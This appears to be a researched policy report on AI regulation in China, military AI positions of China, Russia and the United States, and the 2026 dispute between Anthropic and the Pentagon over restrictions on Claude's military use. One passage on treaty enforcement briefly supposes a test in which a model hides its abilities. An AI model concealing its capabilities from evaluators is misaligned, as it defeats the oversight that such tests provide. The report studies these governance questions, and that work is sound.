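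Zhang thinks outsiders overestimate how strict China's AI rules are. The Chinese government makes AI policy, but it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it is reluctant to restrain them. American chip restrictions have made it more reluctant. In her view, the 2023 measures mostly repeat older laws and give the public little protection. For example, they forbid companies from infringing intellectual property when training models, but do not define what counts as infringement.

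She wrote more bluntly in The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage* that authoritarian countries have laws on privacy and intellectual property, but that the goal of developing AI "often takes precedence, resulting in lax enforcement". Her other example was the United Arab Emirates, where companies could train models on anonymised hospital records.

Zhang's argument is close to Dodge and Hochberg's claim that politics takes precedence over restrictions, but it covers only laws that protect individuals and copyright holders from companies. She does not argue that China is lax about political content, and she says it regulates AI mainly because it fears losing control over public debate. Chen, who calls the system highly restrictive, is mostly describing the content rules. Zhang's and Chen's accounts are compatible if enforcement depends on whom a rule protects.

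Zhang wrote in 2024 that job losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy had not yet become serious threats to social stability. In her view, the government could become strict very quickly if AI caused an accident that frightened the public or the party. She worries that the rules will come too late to prevent such an accident.

### Regulators who cannot refuse

Critics of proposals for an AI treaty also argue that Chinese regulators lack the independence to resist powerful people. They imagine a regulator that enforces a treaty properly at first. Then, under pressure from ministries, local leaders and companies, it accepts an underreported training run or a test in which a model has hidden its abilities. Each concession is small, but together they let a laboratory build something the treaty forbids.

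Local officials might help a successful AI company delay an inspection or influence its safety assessment, because the company brings their city investment and prestige. Similar incentives led local officials to protect polluting factories. Officials in Anhui already take pride in the speech-recognition company iFlytek, as do officials in Guizhou in the province's cloud computing centres. Provincial offices also now handle much of the registration of AI products.

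There is little evidence that this has already happened in AI. In Zhejiang, the home of Alibaba and DeepSeek, the provincial regulator gave large platforms individual advice on compliance during the 2026 campaign, which could be either favouritism or competent supervision. Provincial authorities there have also reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers, which suggests that officials don't simply do whatever the company wants.

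One of the critics' own examples supports the same conclusion. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days before it was due. The decision showed that regulators answer to political leaders, but it went against a rich and well-connected company. A regulator that lacks independence is weak towards companies only when political leaders are indifferent or side with the companies.

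The critics still see some hope for a treaty with China. They point to its civil nuclear industry, where regulators work under party-led ministries but have technical expertise and deal with international inspectors. In their view, expertise and outside checks can partly make up for the regulators' lack of independence.

### Chips, chatbots and a blocked sale

Companies in China have obeyed expensive instructions when the leadership cared about them. By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. That summer Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese app store. Chinese users and businesses lost access to some of the world's best AI tools, although Chinese developers gained a market without their strongest foreign competitors.

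The instructions on chips were harder on the developers. Nvidia, an American company, makes the chips that most of them prefer. In July 2025 the US government allowed it to resume selling China the H20, a chip designed to fit American export limits. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia about possible security flaws, and officials urged companies to avoid the chip. In September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

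The following month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. American export controls had caused part of that fall. When Washington agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200, Chinese officials at first held up imports. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the officials had approved a first batch for several large companies.

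No published law forbade Chinese companies to buy these chips, so the pressure supports the priority claim. The pressure was meant to build up a Chinese chip industry that American sanctions could not harm. The leadership accepted slower AI development for a time to become more self-reliant, and seems to have made exceptions when Chinese developers needed better chips. This shows that the leadership can place heavy burdens on China's AI companies, but not that it would do so to make AI safer.

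The Chinese government's control over AI extends to companies' employees and ownership, and to public debate. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes how the government investigated the purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, by the American company Meta. The government barred Manus executives from leaving the country and eventually blocked the sale on national security grounds. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly had to surrender their passports. Censors have deleted articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island".

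### Which restrictions gave way

| Restriction | Cost to Chinese AI companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of accurate training data | Probably impossible to meet | Dropped from the draft |
| Ban on profiling users | Moderate | Dropped from the draft |
| Political content rules | Continuing cost of tests and filters | Kept and enforced |
| Filing before release | Delay | Kept, but narrower than in the draft |
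| Labels on AI content | Low | Kept and enforced |
| Block on foreign chatbots | Loss of good tools, but less competition | Kept |
| Pressure not to buy Nvidia chips | High for developers | Imposed without a published law, with later exceptions |

The evidence here fits the priority claim well. Restrictions lasted when they served a goal that the leadership had held for years, and evidence of those goals predates the decisions. Beijing had issued dozens of rules on online content before it regulated chatbots, and in 2017 it had announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Courts had little influence on which restrictions lasted, though they can enforce the law against companies. One recently ruled that a company could not dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken over his job.

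However, scholars, companies and rival ministries all influenced the 2023 measures. The leadership could have ignored these groups, but the politics behind the measures included much argument among people with different interests.

The competition claim has mixed support. Competitive pressure probably helped weaken duties that protected users, but it did not end the political content rules. The Carnegie Endowment sees a cycle in which China loosens control when it feels technologically behind and tightens it when it feels strong. The labelling rules of March 2025 fit this cycle less well than they appear to. They followed the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, which restored China's confidence early that year, but the regulator had published a draft in September 2024, before R1 came out.

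No Chinese safety rule has yet been burdensome enough to test the claim properly. The party's leaders called in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, and Xi Jinping has warned that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Sixteen companies announced voluntary safety commitments around the time of R1's release. But the 2023 measures do not cap a model's size or abilities, and the required tests mainly concern the content it produces for the public. The rules on AI companions may cost some companies revenue because they discourage products that people find hard to stop using, but they do not affect the race to build the most capable models.

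A real test would come if a regulator held back one of China's best models because it could help someone make a biological weapon, while American competitors were pulling ahead. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to cooperate on AI "guardrails", which could eventually lead to a rule requiring this. Wang warns that Beijing counts ideological control as part of AI safety, so the two governments may define "safety" differently.

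## Military AI limits in China and Russia

Neither China nor Russia has accepted a binding limit written for military AI. Both have joined the Geneva Conventions and the 1977 protocol that extends them, so the laws of war apply to their AI weapons as to any others. Either government can drop or reinterpret its declarations about military AI without breaking the law.

| Limit | Who accepts it | Status |
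|---|---|---|
| No attacks on civilians; legal review of new weapons | China and Russia | Binding treaties |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that meet five conditions | China | Negotiating position |
| Human control of autonomous weapons, in a form each state chooses | Russia | Negotiating position |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | China and the United States | Joint political statement, 2024 |
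| Channel for reporting AI incidents | China and the United States | Political agreement, 2026 |

Even under the binding rules, each state judges its own compliance. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol obliges a government to check whether a new weapon would be illegal. But as Russia pointed out in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the article sets no procedure for this check, and no government has to publish the result. China publishes no detailed procedures for its reviews, according to *Compliance by Design III*, a commentary from the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute. Outsiders therefore have no regular way to learn whether either country has ever rejected a weapon for being too autonomous.

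### China's five conditions

China has proposed a legal ban, but on a category so narrow that it may contain no weapon any army wants. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to UN talks in Geneva, divides these weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

1. It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
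2. No person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. Once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggested that states work towards banning weapons that have all five characteristics, as they had earlier banned blinding lasers. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the talks, also describes the five as a package. The proposed ban would not cover a weapon that lacks any one of them.

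| Invented weapon | Lethal | No human control | Unstoppable | Indiscriminate | Learns | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm that finds and attacks tanks by itself but obeys a recall signal | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Drone that attacks anyone in a district, ignores recall and runs fixed software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same drone with software that keeps learning in unexpected ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

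The second weapon would already be illegal, because the laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks. The first matters more because armies have good reasons to want it. It would choose and attack targets without human approval, which is what supporters of a treaty most want to prevent, but the ban would not cover it if it had a working off switch.

The paper sets standards for acceptable weapons. They must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the laws of war. But the paper leaves each country to decide how to apply these standards. It also leaves some weapons in neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable category. For example, a drone that attacks only tanks but does not respond to recall signals is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, but it is not unacceptable either, because it is not indiscriminate.

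China argues for a narrow ban on the grounds that autonomy at one stage of an attack need not make the attack indiscriminate, and that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences. This argument has some merit, since warships already carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and few governments want to ban them. Canada raised a different concern at the talks, that the emphasis on lethality could allow autonomous weapons that injure without killing.

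According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, Beijing proposed the same five features in 2018. It therefore did not invent them to excuse the systems its army has sought more recently, though it may have had such systems in mind.

### What the Chinese army wants to buy

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises some of its AI projects to attract bids from commercial companies. Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 for *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026). Most of the requests they reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting.

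Many requests were for decision-support software, which gathers information and suggests options to a commander. One was for a system that would automatically match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, and another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A person supervising 80 drones can launch and recall them, but could hardly examine every target in a fast attack. China's five conditions would allow such a system to choose the targets itself, provided the recall signal worked.

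The requests are weak evidence about weapons that fire on their own. The researchers found none for a major weapons system, had no access to classified purchases, and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises a magazine article on PLA-linked research into lethal drone swarms that would attack with minimal human oversight in urban combat, particularly in a war over Taiwan. In September 2025 the army also paraded autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. But the research may never produce a weapon, and a parade doesn't show whether an aircraft needs permission to fire.

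The Chinese army's official newspaper regularly states that commanders will stay in charge of AI. Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, searched more than 145,000 of its articles for *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). The number stating that a human commander has the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share containing the statement grew only from about 5% to 6%. Lim counted keywords, and cautions that an official newspaper shows what the army authorises, not what its officers believe.

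The promise conflicts with the procurement requests less than it appears to, because the newspaper also discusses giving machines limited autonomy while a commander keeps the power to intervene. An officer who assigns 80 drones to an area and can cancel the mission has the final say in that sense, even if software picks every target.

### Why no Chinese court or company can object

The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. China's administrative litigation law bars courts from hearing complaints about acts of state in national defence, and the military courts are subordinate to the commission. According to the Lieber Institute's commentary, China's National Defense Law affirms that the country will observe its treaties. But no independent judge can hold the leadership to that promise. Besides commanding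 the army, the commission helps oversee its technology through its role in administering export controls on military goods.

A Chinese company can decline to bid for a small contract, but it would have no independent court to turn to if the army used its software in a way it had forbidden, or if officials punished it for refusing to cooperate. China's leadership has pressed the country's largest technology companies to give up American chips without publishing a law, and it would be unlikely to need one to get their help with a weapon. In the United States, a company can sue the government, although judges there are also reluctant to overrule the military.

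If Xi decided to drop a limit on military AI, almost nobody on the Central Military Commission could argue for keeping it. Jessica Weeks argued that senior officers in some dictatorships can punish a leader for a reckless decision, but Xi has removed most of the officers who might have done so. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the commission's vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. The commission had seven members in 2022. According to Lim, the only two left are Xi and a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field, and the commission can no longer function as a party committee.

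### The party's interest in controlling its army

Xi has his own reasons to restrict autonomous weapons. A ruler who investigates his top generals presumably does not want machines that could start a war he did not order. The party already imposes burdensome political controls on chatbots although no court forces it to, and it might keep a burdensome limit on weapons for a similar reason.

This interest is in control from the top, however, which does not require a junior officer to approve each attack. A leader who distrusts his officers may even prefer software that carries out his orders exactly. Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Lim thinks the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both come from Xi's distrust of the army. The army's newspaper has not endorsed replacing commanders with software. It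 insists that only a commander can bear responsibility for war, and it argues this on operational grounds more than 20 times as often as on grounds of party control. Lim suggests the argument may also protect the standing of professional officers.

Xi may not know whether units follow his orders on human control. Disciplinary regulations from the end of 2025 warned the army against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The newspaper used the Chinese term for data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025. Lim worries that frightened officers will send false reports to their superiors and that military AI will then learn from those reports. The same officers could also falsely report that a person had approved every target, much as managers of Chinese power stations seem to have misreported their sulphur emissions.

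### Russia's case against new rules

Russia has not proposed any ban on autonomous weapons. In its 2024 submission, it saw no convincing reason to restrict them immediately or to adapt the laws of war to them, and it called even talks on "rules of behaviour" premature. It voted against draft UN resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024 (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024). Its stated priority is to balance humanitarian concerns with states' "legitimate defense interests". It also argues that these weapons can put fewer civilians at risk because they can be more accurate than human operators, whose mental and physical state impairs their judgement.

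Russia's preferred definition of an autonomous weapon covers only a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that works without any involvement of an operator. Ordnance includes bombs and shells, and arguably drones that explode on their targets, so the definition could exclude such a drone even if it chose its own target. Russia is not offering to ban the weapons that meet this definition, but the definition would limit what a future treaty could cover.

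Russia says that people should control autonomous weapons and be able to deactivate them, but it wants each state to choose the form of control, which need not be direct. The methods it accepts include reliable design, testing, trained operators, and limits on the type of target, the area and the length of the mission. If an officer sent a drone to search ten square kilometres for an hour and attack anything that looked like a military vehicle, Russia could say that the drone was under human control because the officer had set those limits. Russia rejects the stricter phrase "meaningful human control", which many other governments favour, on the grounds that it has no general relation to law.

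Domestic rules add little restraint. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), by Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, Russia's armed forces have had internal guidelines on AI weapons since 2022, and Russian criminal law punishes breaches of the laws of war. But the prosecutors and commanders who would enforce these rules answer to the leadership that makes them.

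Dodge and Hochberg expect governments like Russia's to sign limits and then cheat, but Russia has openly refused limits on autonomous weapons. If signing had no drawbacks, Russia could have endorsed a ban and ignored it, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Perhaps it thinks that even a treaty without inspectors would give other states grounds to accuse it, or would strengthen objections from countries it wants to keep as partners.

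### Autonomy in drones over Ukraine

Software can take over some stages of a drone attack while people keep the rest. In target recognition, a program marks a shape on the operator's screen as a probable tank, and the operator decides whether to attack. In terminal guidance, the operator picks the tank and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. A fully autonomous drone would search an area, choose the tank and attack it without anyone having selected that target. UN guidance quoted in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) uses the term "autonomous weapons" for this last kind of system.

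Mako places Russia's drones in Ukraine in the earlier stages. He writes that machine vision helps them navigate and recognise targets, while a human commander makes the final decision to attack. His article is a legal commentary and he did not examine captured drones, so there may be exceptions. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few cases in conflict zones, but not widely. ABC News does not identify the armies that used them.

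Jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a reason to remove the operator, because the radio link is the easiest part of the system for an enemy to attack. This is the kind of pressure behind the competition claim. But Russia has responded partly with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, so an operator can steer the drone or call off the attack until the last moment. The cable limits where the drone can fly, so the pressure to automate longer-range attacks will probably continue.

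Direct human control has not protected civilians. Mako writes that Russian forces have used these cable-guided drones to hunt civilians deliberately, a practice nicknamed "human safari". In 2025, short-range drones killed 577 civilians in the war and injured 3,288, a total 120% higher than the year before. Deliberate attacks on civilians violate treaties that Russia has ratified. A rule requiring a person to approve every target would not have prevented the deliberate attacks, because a person did approve them.

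### The nuclear statement and the incident channel

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. The quoted wording comes from the White House's account of their meeting. The agreement is not a treaty and does not provide for inspections. Russia, which has far more nuclear weapons than China, took no part in it.

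The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. AI could still analyse warnings of an attack, estimate how reliable they are and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to decide might do little more than accept the recommendation. Lonergan argues that bringing AI into nuclear powers' decision-making could be destabilising, even if neither government hands over the launch decision.

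Both leaders can easily keep this promise, because breaking it would mean giving up their most important military decision. The fact that it still stands is therefore weak evidence that China would keep a limit that required a sacrifice. The United States also could not easily tell if China had broken the promise, because the difference might be a few lines of code in a command centre.

The next joint agreement, on communication, came in September 2026, when Xi visited President Trump in Washington. Days earlier, American and Chinese officials had discussed AI alongside their trade consultations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Xi and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The Chinese account of the meeting added that "AI must be kept under human control". The two governments also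 agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the channel have no enforcement or verification and would not slow AI development in either country. She calls them confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. In a crisis, it could be valuable for one government to warn the other that a malfunctioning system is not an attack. But Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. A government could say nothing about a serious accident and still claim to have kept the agreement. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve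 America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The United States and China planned another exchange on AI for November. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected it to cover the testing of advanced models before release and ways to keep "human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither subject. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen in the week of 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had announced no separate date for the AI exchange and had not said who would staff the channel. Public statements up to that date do not show that the exchange took place or produced anything.

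### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to a UN transcript, a group of experts from the member states adopted a report on 4 September 2026 that listed possible elements of an agreement but did not specify whether it should be binding. The full conference met in Geneva that November to decide what to do next.

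Seven countries, among them Brazil, Mexico and Austria, campaigned hardest for binding rules. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating such rules or were open to it, according to Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who writes for Lex International, a group that advocates new treaties, describes how the two countries gradually weakened the proposal. Russia began by blocking the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the text were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and the weaker alternatives included "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the supporters of a treaty offered to negotiate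 an "instrument" that might not be binding but would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia still refused, reportedly because its delegates had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

UN talks on an autonomous weapons treaty collapsed after Russia objected, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which follows the Guardian's report. Experts will draft an instrument on these weapons in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterward whether it should be binding.

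Russia and the United States both resisted a binding rule, although of the two only the United States has independent courts to hold its leaders to a treaty. This fits the rival thesis that a country's type of government has little effect on what it does about military AI. It is also compatible with the advocates' claim, which implies only that the United States would keep a rule once it had accepted one. A government that took its treaties seriously might even be more careful about joining them.

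China's part is harder to judge. The accounts by Jurist, ABC News and Løvold name Russia and the United States, but not China, as the states that resisted. China's *Working paper* (2025) had called the convention "irreplaceable" and supported all work under it. But the decision needed consensus, so China also accepted the final text. Because Russia objected first, China did not have to show whether it would accept a ban beyond its five conditions. It will have to do so if the experts' draft covers every weapon that selects and attacks people without human approval.

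### Breaches, loopholes and hidden software

Russia's deliberate use of drones against civilians is the clearest breach of a commitment in this record. It violates the laws of war, which apply whether or not the drones use AI, so it does not show a government abandoning an AI limit. Russia's conduct in Geneva broke no commitment, because a state may refuse to negotiate.

China's proposed ban is narrow enough to allow its planned drone swarms, and Russia's idea of human control could allow a Russian drone that hunts for targets by itself. If either country used such weapons, critics could fairly accuse it of exploiting its own definitions, but they could not show that it had broken a promise. Both governments seem to have let military competition influence which limits they would accept. As a result, neither has yet had to choose between keeping an AI limit and gaining a military advantage,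 which is the choice the competition claim is about.

Outsiders cannot observe whether a person really approves each target, or how far a nuclear commander relies on AI advice. A drone that waits for an operator's permission can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could remove the need for permission overnight. Investigators might recover the software from a drone that crashed in Ukraine, but China's new weapons have not been used in a war, so foreign governments have far less to examine.

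## Military AI and landmine limits in the United States and Europe

Courts in the United States and the countries of the European Union can rule against the government, but neither the US nor the EU has a general law limiting how armed forces use AI. American limits come mainly from Pentagon policy and contracts with AI companies, and the EU's AI law excludes military systems. Landmines provide a harder test of legal limits. In 2025 and 2026, five European democracies gave up a binding ban on them because they feared Russia.

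### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets by itself. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version also contains no such ban or requirement.

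A new autonomous weapon normally has to pass two reviews. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before the armed forces can use it, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it. The reviewers check, among other things, that testing has been realistic, that lawyers have examined the weapon, and that it will stop the attack or ask for instructions if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended.

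Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, including those that attack only targets a person has selected and supervised guns that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The directive does not cover cyber weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons binds its staff, but it is policy, not law. A deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the 2023 text, and a successor could replace it with a weaker one. Since December 2023 Congress has required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, which makes it hard to weaken in secret but doesn't give Congress a veto. Courts are unlikely to enforce it, because the people with the most reason to object to an American autonomous weapon are its targets abroad.

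### The "any lawful use" memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior commanders and officials a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He described military AI as a race and wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. He also ordered the department to create a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements Congress has not written into law. That power seems broad enough to cover the reviews in Directive 3000.09, though the memorandum does not mention the directive.

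Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. A company that accepted this language could no longer forbid uses that the law allows. Since Directive 3000.09 is not a law, the phrase arguably covers even the use of an autonomous weapon that has not undergone the directive's reviews, provided that use complies with the laws of war.

Hegseth, who runs the armed forces of a state with strong courts, gave rivalry as the reason to accept more risk. Few governments have stated the reasoning behind the competition claim so plainly in writing.

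### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history, most of which neither side disputes. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

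In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

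Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

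Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use its tools within the law. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted to use AI for either prohibited purpose, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

### The government's measures

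On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

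On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Congress passed the first in about 2010 to protect military computer systems from sabotage by adversaries. The second was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Emil Michael, an under secretary, justified the designation in a four-page memorandum, writing that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", that the company had demanded an approval role in operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. The morning after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

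### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the two laws go to different places.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation under the older law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
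| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Gave Anthropic final judgment on most of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by 2–1 |

In March the California judge, Rita Lin, wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). The Pentagon's technology chief responded that the ban still stood (Breaking Defense, 2026). He was partly right, because the designation under the 2018 law was before the other court.

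The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI while the United States was fighting Iran. After this decision, contractors could not use Claude on defence contracts, but civilian agencies could still buy it.

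Lin's final ruling in August went further than her first. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once it was running on military systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its only remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it the notice and chance to respond that the Constitution requires. She also found that Hegseth had no legal power to order the boycott by military contractors.

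A month later, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude was a security risk under the 2018 law, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. At the hearing in May, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The majority also disagreed with Lin about the motive, attributing the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

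On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the government has lost its wider ban in California, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

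### What the courts protected

Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government, its right to a fair process before punishment, and the limits Congress had placed on Hegseth's power to blacklist suppliers. She did not protect either restriction on military AI, and wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Hegseth could therefore buy a model without the two restrictions even if Anthropic won completely. On the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon.

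Protecting a company can still affect military AI indirectly. A supplier that can refuse the government without facing ruin has some bargaining power. If all the leading developers insisted on the same restriction, the Pentagon would have to accept it or use worse models. Chinese developers lack this protection, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens it in the United States. While the ruling stands, a company that insists on limiting how the military uses its product risks being excluded as a security threat.

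The government also has a reasonable argument about who should set the limits, because nobody elected Amodei and a private company's terms of service are a poor substitute for a public rule on autonomous weapons. Unless Congress writes such a rule, American judges have little to enforce in this area beyond the laws of war, and they seldom hear cases about those.

### The EU's military exemption

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, not the user. A program that finds tanks in drone footage is exempt, but the Act would apply if a police force later used the same program to find cars.

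Competition explains only part of the Act's military exemption, so the exemption is weaker support than it seems for the rival thesis that democracies exempt their armed forces. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the European Commission's first draft of the Act already excluded purely military AI in April 2021, before ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The final text extended the exclusion to national security.

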